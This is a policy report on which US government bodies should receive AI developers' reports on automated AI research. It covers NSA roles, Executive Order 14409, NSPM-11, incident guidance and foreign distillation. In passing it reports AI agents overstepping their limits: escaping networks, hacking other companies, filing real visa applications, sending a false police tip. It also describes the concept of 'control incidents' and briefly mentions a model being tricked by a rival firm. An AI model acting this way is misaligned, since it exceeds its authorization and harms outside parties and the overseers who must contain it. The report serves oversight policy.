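# Intelligence and defense agencies as recipients of reports on AI companies' automated research

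## What would the reports contain, and which agencies might receive them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. In the United States, several proposals would have the companies report on this work to the federal government, including how much of the research AI does and what has gone wrong. There is less agreement about who in government should read the reports. One candidate is a civilian office in the Commerce Department. The others are intelligence and defense agencies, chiefly the National Security Agency (NSA), and some of those agencies are also customers of the companies.

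Automated AI research means using AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing better AI systems. The term covers both an engineer who has a model fix a bug in a training script and a company that lets AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code) conduct experiments overnight. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines it just as broadly, as any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research and development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reserves "fully automated" for the case where AI systems run the entire process. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached that stage.

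Much of the work depends on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before its public release and sometimes without one.

Both companies have published their own measurements of how far this has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization as of mid-August 2026, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the humans'. Running time is a poor measure of results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the count as one that finds something. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents produced.

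Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to AL4 on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to the reporter Raj in *AI is now building AI*. Claude did none of the work at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based its estimate on internal records that included messages on Slack, the workplace chat service.

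A government office that received both numbers could not tell which company was further along in automating its research, because one is a count of hours and the other is based on classifying tasks. OpenAI also still calls its measurements preliminary. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had earlier asked the government to lead the writing of formal standards for how and when developers should measure automated AI research and other capabilities. It made the request in its comment on the White House's AI Action Plan.

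### Why outsiders cannot see this work

Anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do, but those tests don't show what work it has done for the company that built it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence therefore has to come from inside the companies.

In the meantime, outsiders guess. When OpenAI published a chart of how much its median researcher spent on AI per day, Willison (2026), a software developer who follows the industry closely on his blog, noticed that the figure rose from roughly $150 in July to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. He may well be right, but he had to infer from spending data when the company began using a much stronger model for its own research,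 which is one of the first things an overseer would want to know.

Even a company's fuller account can be disputed. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, reviewers of Anthropic's February 2026 account of these risks doubted its survey evidence, because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. They also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial speed-up before full automation. A recipient therefore needs the standing to question the company and staff who know what to ask. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own employees, but the plan is voluntary and the company can presumably reverse it.

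The law requires little disclosure about automated research. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, point to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internally deployed models. Neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. By their reading, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internally deployed model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

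### What a report could hold

An internal research report is a developer's account to government of its automated AI research. No agreed template exists, but Fist and colleagues, in August 2026, sorted the useful information into five categories, and their list is the most detailed starting point available:

1. General AI capabilities and the science of AI. This takes in how internally deployed systems perform on long and messy tasks, the scaling laws that relate resources spent to capability gained, and how much of recent progress came from each ingredient, such as better algorithms or better data.
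2. Capabilities that matter for AI research in particular. These are test results on software and hardware engineering, on thinking up experiments and running them, and on managing a research program.
3. The company's own automation. Examples are the number of human researchers against the amount of AI use, the computing power that goes to AI-designed as opposed to human-designed experiments, how often a person reviews delegated work, and the gap in capability between the internal models and the public ones.
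4. Risk management and incidents: the company's framework for handling the risks of automation, what it actually does under that framework, and what has gone wrong.
5. Model behavior specifications, the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its model to follow.

Some categories could justify much more secrecy than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their behavior specifications. Fist and colleagues think most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the industry-wide metrics on the science of AI, so publishing them would reveal little. They make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Figures on a single company's automation are commercially sensitive, but Fist and colleagues think the public interest outweighs that.

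Fist and colleagues therefore generally prefer publication, with a government-only channel for some particularly sensitive information. They want legal mandates only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and behavior specifications, which leaves the first three categories to voluntary disclosure. A company's lawyers would surely count much more information as sensitive than a think tank does. Still, if Fist and colleagues are even roughly right, the dispute over whether a secret agency should receive a report concerns only part of it, because the rest would be public.

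Two bills in Congress would make some of this mandatory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential reports summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced a month earlier, would extend reporting to internal-only models, including any that had shown, unprompted, an ability to materially accelerate or automate AI research.

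### The agencies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and other electronic signals, and it protects the encryption that secures the government's own sensitive communications. It belongs to the Defense Department, but its director answers to both the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post report. The current director, General Joshua Rudd, also commands US Cyber Command, a military combatant command. A report sent to the NSA therefore goes to an agency that is part of both intelligence and defense. Unlike the FBI, the NSA has no police function and its staff make no arrests, according to TechTarget's *What is the NSA and how does it work?*

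Inside the NSA, the unit closest to the subject is the AI Security Center, announced in 2023 as part of the agency's cybersecurity mission. The NSA describes the center's goal as defending the nation's AI through intelligence-driven collaboration with industry, universities and other parts of government. The center's place in the agency is uncertain. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported in September that Rudd was replacing the existing directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, all due to be fully operational by January 2027. Matishak's sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center. If a statute named the AI Security Center as a recipient today, the center might have a different boss or a different job by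 the time the first report arrived.

The rest of the Defense Department (called the Department of War in current executive documents) raises, equips and commands the armed forces. The DNI, currently Jay Clayton, coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, mainly from human sources.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads counterintelligence inside the United States, detecting, blocking and misleading foreign spies. AI companies most need to guard their model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Fist and colleagues want the FBI, NSA and CIA to work together to track foreign espionage against AI companies, and they expect the weights and the research behind them to become more valuable to spies as automation advances.

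The civilian counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models and develops guidelines for them. Fist and colleagues would make it the government's central hub for AI expertise, with Commerce as the lead department on frontier AI. CAISI is small, and the Institute for Progress has recommended that it grow to 184 staff with a budget of at least $84 million a year. Outside estimates put the NSA's workforce above 30,000. Most of those people presumably have nothing to do with AI, so the totals overstate the NSA's advantage, but the NSA could still find another fifty people more easily than CAISI could.

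### Five roles that the debate tends to merge

"The NSA should be involved" can mean at least five different things. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, an earlier proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, made a similar distinction among three roles in reporting dangerous capabilities: finders discover a capability, coordinators collect and route the reports, and defenders act on them. Internal research reports need a somewhat finer division.

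The primary recipient is the agency that gets the report from the developer and may ask questions about it. As METR's review of Anthropic shows, the power to ask questions matters because a company's first account is seldom complete. An onward recipient gets whatever the primary recipient decides to pass along, which may be all or part of the report, and it may have no right to question the company.

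CAISI tests models by running them and measuring what they can do. The NSA also has a part in this work, since Executive Order 14409 has its director determine which models pass a classified threshold for cyber capability. Testing requires access to a model, which a report does not provide. But a report on research covers matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as how often a human checks the agents' work.

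Fist and colleagues consider the NSA well placed to inform AI companies' security efforts. The help they envision from the NSA, FBI and CIA includes closer monitoring of applications, tighter compartments for information, physical surveillance, and operations to mislead industrial spies. Agencies acting as security advisers could provide most of this help without learning what share of a company's research AI performs.

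Finally, intelligence agencies buy AI, and the reasons a customer has to be curious about an unreleased model have little to do with oversight. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the agencies to buy AI faster and expand their partnerships with industry. The CIA has since opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies, and it has already dealt with Amazon, Google and SpaceX, among others. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that the NSA wants AI to help its analysts search large stores of data.

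One agency can hold several of these roles, and this helps because a tester who has read the report knows what to test for. But each role needs its own justification. The NSA's good advice on keeping intruders out does not by itself show that companies should send it their research reports.

### A hypothetical report

An example makes the choice easier to think about. The following report is hypothetical, and so is the developer that sends it. It has four items:

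- (a) The share of research tasks led by AI rose from 5% to 40% in six months.
- (b) An unreleased model is far ahead of the company's public one.
- (c) An agent once left the network it had permission to use.
- (d) An unknown party tried to log in to the server that holds the training code.

Items (a) and (b) both belong to the third category, the company's own automation. The rise in (a) is of the same order as the one Anthropic published about itself, so it is hard to argue that such a figure must stay secret. Whoever receives it should be able to ask how the company counted tasks and what the humans were still doing. Item (b) is more sensitive because a foreign intelligence service, like an official, would want to know how far ahead the model is and at what.

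Item (c) is an incident and falls in the fourth category. The obvious questions are technical: what the agent reached, whether it did any harm there, and why the controls failed.

Item (d) does not fit neatly into any of the five categories. The fourth covers incidents that arise from automation, and an attempt to break into a server need not arise from it. Fist and colleagues address espionage elsewhere, in their recommendation to the intelligence agencies. A report built strictly on their list might therefore omit the item that most obviously calls for an intelligence agency. The company may be unable to tell whether the unknown party was a criminal, a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

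It might also have been an AI agent. Fist and colleagues list agents among the possible thieves of a company's research, and in this example the company already knows that one of its own agents escaped. An official who received only (d) would probably start looking for a foreign spy, and one who received only (c) would have no reason to check the server's login records.

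## What do these agencies already learn from AI developers?

The NSA and the Defense Department already have several ways to learn about unreleased AI models, nearly all of them voluntary for the companies. Most of these channels cover what a model can do or an incident it caused. They provide very little information about how a company uses its models to build the next one. In 2024 the Commerce Department was the government's main contact with AI developers, but the security agencies have since taken on a larger role.

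### The 2024 arrangements

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required some AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information from companies. The requirement applied to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached at the time. These developers had to report training under way or planned, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

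Commerce began collecting this information in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly and answer follow-up questions. The bureau never issued a final rule. President Trump rescinded the underlying order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

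The government has once before required something like a periodic report from AI developers. It did so under a defense statute but had the reports sent to a civilian department. The 2023 list of what to report left out how much of the research AI was doing, presumably because AI was doing little of it at the time.

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, made a civilian office, Commerce's AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025), the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing before or after release. The institute would run unclassified tests for a range of dangers. The NSA's AI Security Center would develop the ability to run fast classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would handle classified tests for nuclear risks.

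That division is no longer required, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, rescinds and replaces the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The new memorandum's long list of addressees does not include Commerce, and its public text gives the department no task.

CAISI has kept testing models all the same. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before launch, according to Gold (2026), *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, for CNN. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told CNN that the center had far fewer staff and far less computing power than the companies. The new agreements bring the number of developers covered to five, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed earlier, according to The Decoder's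 *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. They allow testing in classified environments, and the developers also provide versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the models would do without them.

CAISI can therefore do some secret work, and the 2024 memorandum's separation of civilian and classified testing had already weakened before NSPM-11 ended it. Civilian testing also doesn't guarantee openness. The Congressional Research Service points out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

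### Executive Order 14409

The government's main current scheme for seeing unreleased models comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Section 3 puts three officials in charge: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. The three officials had 60 days, until August 1, to set up the scheme. They must consult other offices, including Commerce, through its standards institute NIST.

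Section 3(a) of the order creates a classified benchmarking process to test how well a model can carry out or assist cyber operations. The NSA director uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department has no part in this step. The order does not define the threshold, and officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning why.

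Some of the secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government that knew the threshold would learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported that lawmakers had complained that the administration's whole approach was "ad-hoc".

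Section 3(b)(i) lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. This clause can give the government its earliest view of a company's work, since a model can be under development for months before anyone outside the company hears of it. But the developer has to ask, and the government decides only whether the model is good enough at hacking to meet the definition.

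Under Section 3(b)(ii), developers can let "the Federal Government" use a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The clause doesn't specify which agency gets the model. It makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure. The limits on use give a developer grounds to insist that the government use the model only for testing. The details would have to be in the agreements, and the order contains no default rule that applies if a developer doesn't negotiate one.

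The 30 days also count back from when a company shares a model with outside partners, so the access window can open long after internal use begins. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to write code and run experiments for five months, and plans to show it to outside partners on July 1. The window would open in June at the earliest. If the company used the model only internally, to build a successor, the window would never open. The company could have approached the NSA in January under the previous clause, but no rule would have required it to.

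Under section 3(b)(iii), the government and the developers choose together which trusted partners get early access. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. This covers only requirements to get permission first, which are different from a duty to report what a company has done. It also limits only what officials may claim to do under this section, and doesn't restrict what Congress can pass.

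Sections 2(d) and 4 of the order also affect what the agencies learn. Section 2(d) establishes a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the Treasury runs with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies can take part voluntarily. Since the best models now find vulnerabilities by themselves, the clearinghouse could give the NSA a good idea of what those models can do in practice. Under section 4, the attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to do it. A company whose agent has unintentionally entered someone else's server might therefore want legal advice before volunteering the details. The use limits in section 3(b)(ii) apply to model access, and the order has no equivalent limits for accounts of incidents.

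The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary scheme could miss things if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results. The answers would tell the NSA somewhat more about the research itself, but the questions would come up informally during a test, and a company could presumably refuse to answer them.

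### What the NSA is supposed to do with AI companies

NSPM-11 is mostly about giving AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, but Section 4(c) concerns the companies' own security. It directed the defense and energy secretaries, the DNI and the NSA director, working through the AI Security Center, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. They had 120 days, until early October 2026. The memorandum specifically mentions malicious distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers.

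The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help with vetting staff, joint security research, and better physical and cyber protection for data centers. The government may also give AI companies the kind of technical support it gives to defense contractors. This expands the AI Security Center's work. The NSA (2025) described the center as the focal point for securing AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, which would include an AI company only to the extent that it sold to the military.

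In principle, most of the help in section 4(c) goes from the government to the company, but an agency that advises a company also learns a good deal about it. Someone who helps vet a research team's staff will know who is on the team, and someone who helps protect a data center will have some idea of what runs there. However, this doesn't give officials a document they could compare with last quarter's, and a company worried about the NSA knowing too much could choose what to give it access to.

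Other parts of the memorandum help the agencies learn more about the models themselves. Section 4(a) orders faster buying of AI to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Under section 5(f), the NSA director and the DNI help lead the writing of standard methods for testing AI used in national security, at whatever level of classification they need.

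A classified annex to NSPM-11 is also due by early September 2026. The public text defines "AI incident response" (roughly, dealing with failures, data leaks and attacks that affect AI systems) but never uses the term. The definition might be left over from an earlier draft, or the annex might use it. The public parts of NSPM-11 don't require any developer to report on its research, but an outsider can't be sure about the rest.

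On August 27 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), which relayed reporting by the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, the NSA was talking to the leading developers about the voluntary testing program. Kosiba didn't name the companies or confirm that any had given the agency an unreleased model. He also didn't say whether the arrangement for pre-release access was fully running, although the deadline for designing it had passed four weeks earlier.

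"Access" could mean at least three different things here: using a model that the company hosts, running one inside a government system, or using one to test the security of classified networks. Only the second comes close to having the model in the building. And Kosiba's wish covered both testing and acquisition, since the NSA also wants better tools for its own staff. (It had lost some in June, when, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported, a quarrel between the government and Anthropic cut off parts of the agency.)

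The program would not cover "all the models." Earlier in August the White House had told developers that it would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes some sense for released models, because the NSA can download them too, but less for the months before release, when the weights are not yet public and the developer may already be using the model for research.

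The government appears to have published almost nothing since then about how the program works. As of early December 2026, there was no public count of the models tested, no list of participants and no account of a case in which the NSA director had ruled on a model. Outsiders can't tell whether the program is active but secret or barely running.

### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

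There has been more public activity on incidents. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists four leaders. Two come from intelligence or defense: Clayton, the DNI, who chairs the force, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. The other two are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

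Its first case arrived within days. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8 that a model in testing had filed 20 visa applications on the department's live website, one in May and the rest in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form and looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

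The force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and it called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the force's statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. A week later, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He would have had no need to consider it if the law already required it. For now, it seems to be a strong request from officials whom the companies don't want to antagonize.

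The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that this began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, which would end in mid-February 2027. The force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. According to the Wall Street Journal's description of the charter, repeated in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the force is to review the government's existing mechanisms for reporting hacks, breaches and other incidents, then recommend improvements under existing authorities. The force's time can be extended, or an agency can take over its functions.

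The force also gave Michael the job of designing the process by which AI companies would report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other incidents. This is probably the most important fact in the arrangement for anyone who wants a civilian recipient, because it means a senior Defense Department official is drawing up the form, the deadline and the recipient for these reports. He could still choose a civilian recipient. Nobody has announced a choice, and the force appears to have published no findings by early December.

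*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) opened a second channel on October 16, the day after the meeting. It is a voluntary guide for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents. NIST's contribution comes from CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the NSA's comes from its AI Security Center, which has also been renamed.

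The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Examples of control incidents include unauthorized messages to outsiders and unauthorized payments. The definition excludes events in which an attacker slipped the agent malicious instructions. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, as Hoefer notes, so the definition covers much of what can go wrong during internal deployment. The guide also covers near-misses, which stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

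The ninth of the guide's ten practices is "Notify Government". Companies should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they should also voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with both the NIST center and the NSA center. So for this one kind of event, the government has already chosen a civilian body and an intelligence agency to receive the same information. The choice drew little comment. It isn't clear how the guide will fit with whatever Michael designs.

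What agencies learn depends heavily on how promptly companies notice and report incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, gives examples of long delays. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and the company didn't detect it for 72 days. OpenAI informed Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Between July and October, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents acting without authorization in training or evaluation, about half of which reached an outside party. By the executive's own count, the true number is probably over 80. He sells security products, and his count may be too high. Even if there were only about 30 cases, agencies learned about many of them late.

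The companies' other promises would be carried out mainly by private parties. Under the accord they signed with Trump in late September, they are to monitor their models' capabilities through internal teams, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to supervise the work. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on a meeting between the companies and officials in early December, gives deadlines of the end of 2026 for the teams and auditors and January 31, 2027, for the committee's first meeting. The auditors could learn more about internal research than any agency knows. The force could still settle whether they would pass that information on to the government, and to whom.

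### The bills in Congress

Legislation would give the reporting a firmer basis, and the two most relevant bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), would both place it under the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act's periodic summaries are the closest thing to an internal research report proposed at the federal level so far. But they would summarize risk, so a company that had automated half its research and judged the danger to be small could presumably cover the automation in a paragraph.

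The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would help less than it appears to, because such deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident. If this one does, it would have changed nothing during the 72 days when Anthropic didn't know about the Philadelphia tip, though it might have shortened any delay afterwards.

A bill has to address confidentiality and onward sharing separately. A promise to keep a report confidential protects the company from public disclosure, but it doesn't by itself settle whether Commerce may, must or must not give the NSA a copy. If Commerce had to share the reports, the NSA would in effect be a recipient. If Commerce could decide for itself, sharing would depend on its relations with the NSA and could change with each new secretary.

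California already has a small working version of the civilian model. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months by default. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents and may pass those on to the federal government, so information about internal deployment could reach Washington through the state.

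Another proposal in Washington would create an AI incident program inside the Defense Department. The program would compete directly with the two Commerce bills if it covered events inside the companies' own research as well as AI systems the military uses. If it covered only systems the military uses, it would be routine record-keeping, like a register of aircraft faults.

*United States*, Tam's survey of frontier AI rules from late November 2026, found that Congress had not yet passed any of the bipartisan proposals for audits and incident reporting. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

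The new Congress may be friendlier to mandatory incident reporting. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, and thinks such a requirement might win enough votes from both parties to survive a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. He advocates such laws and calls the signs of a supermajority less than clear. Under his version, companies would report to Congress itself, a third kind of recipient alongside civilian departments and intelligence agencies. Congress has few staff who could understand a technical report on automated research.

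### What a test of a model leaves out

The government now has a fairly elaborate scheme for testing models' cyber capabilities, but no general scheme for receiving reports on AI companies' internal research. The tests don't show how a company uses a model in its research, because the model's score at breaking into a dummy network would be the same whether the company had never used it or had let it run every experiment for months.

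A model's skill at hacking is only a rough guide to how much research a company has automated. A model that is very good at hacking is probably also very good at programming, which is a large part of AI research, so a covered model is likely to be a useful researcher. But a company might automate much of its work with many copies of a model that falls below the NSA's threshold, or keep a covered model away from research because the company doesn't yet trust it.

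Coverage of the four items in the hypothetical report is patchy. No federal channel covers item (a), the rise in AI-led research tasks from 5% to 40%. Officials would learn of it if the company published or mentioned the figure. They might learn of item (b), the unreleased model's lead over the public one, if the company volunteered the model for testing under Executive Order 14409. The testers would then see how far ahead it was at cyber operations, but would have to guess about its lead in other areas.

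Item (c), the agent that left its permitted network, is well covered by written guidance. It fits the October guide's definition of a control incident, so the company should tell both the NIST center and the NSA center. The Super Intelligence Force would also expect to be told.

Item (d), in which an unknown party tried to log in to the server with the training code, is harder to classify because the company has to decide what kind of event it is reporting before it knows who the party was. If it was an outside intruder, the event would be an ordinary cybersecurity matter for CISA or the FBI, or for the NSA if the company had joined a partnership under NSPM-11. If it was the company's own escaped agent, the event would be a control incident or a near-miss and belong with item (c).

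In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal intended to supply the missing item (a). It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Clayton's task force was still working out the government's relationship with developers when the proposal appeared, so an intelligence chief will have a large say in whether it advances.

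## What could an intelligence agency do with a report that a civilian agency could not?

An intelligence agency can compare what an AI company reports with what the agency has secretly learned about foreign spies, which a civilian agency could do only if someone shared the intelligence with it. The case for sending reports on internal research to the NSA or a similar agency depends on that difference, and it holds only if four things are true: foreign spies want the companies' internal research, the agencies know things about those spies that the companies don't, combining that knowledge with a report produces warnings that neither would produce alone, and someone can act on the warnings.

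Nobody appears to have published a proposal to make the NSA the primary recipient of these reports. People who make parts of the argument use them to support narrower proposals. General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, made an early version of part of it in 2023 when he announced the AI Security Center. As quoted in Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*, he said that AI security required understanding foreign intelligence threats to AI systems and how to counter them. He was arguing for a center that would work with companies and write guidance, which it could do without requiring companies to report on their research.

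The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece published before the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, comes closest to making the full argument. It calls for officials to learn about companies' internal models, including those that will never go on sale, because Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about them than American national security leaders do. But it doesn't name the NSA as the office that should collect this information. It proposes that the intelligence agencies detect foreign operations against AI developers and brief the companies.

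### Are spies after internal research?

A few public cases involve material from inside AI companies. According to The Cipher Brief, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of how the company's systems were designed. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, as described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

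There is far more evidence about the copying of released models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot, for instance, used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

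This is only indirect evidence that spies want internal research, because distillation requires access to the model, and outsiders can't use a model that never leaves the company. They would have to steal its weights, or the code and notes used to build it, or find an employee willing to hand them over.

The incentive to steal AI models is probably growing. Fist and colleagues put the American lead over China at about eight months and cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add roughly seven more. If companies get better at blocking distillation while their internal models pull further ahead of their public ones, theft becomes a more attractive way to catch up. A stolen model that could do AI research would also help the thief build the next one.

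Theft also seems feasible. Fist and colleagues write that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights and that the companies can't currently stop them. They also say no commercial AI data center comes close to SL-5, the level on the research organization RAND's AI security scale that is meant to hold off the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. There appears to be no confirmed public case of a foreign government stealing a leading model's weights, but a competent thief would try to hide the theft.

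So it's reasonable to treat internal research as a target, even though the public evidence is mostly about something else.

### What the agencies know about the spies

The September advisory is the best public sample of what the agencies know. It describes "transfer stations", gray-market services that resell access to American models and hide where the requests come from. The Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. Their software switches routes automatically when an American company blocks one, and they test the answers for signs that the American company has started tampering with them. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

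Some of this needn't have come from spying. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, seven months before the advisory, American developers disclosed industrial-scale copying, and Google's threat analysts reported attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities.

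A company can see suspicious accounts in its own logs, but it can't easily see what happens to the answers its models give them. Intelligence probably contributed most to the claims about which American models helped train which Chinese ones, and to the judgment about the Chinese government. That's an inference, because the agencies didn't publish their evidence.

The secrecy makes mistakes hard to resolve. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, or they may have merged several campaigns into one list. A reader cannot tell which explanation is right. A company that received a secret warning could likewise be unable to resolve an apparent mistake in it.

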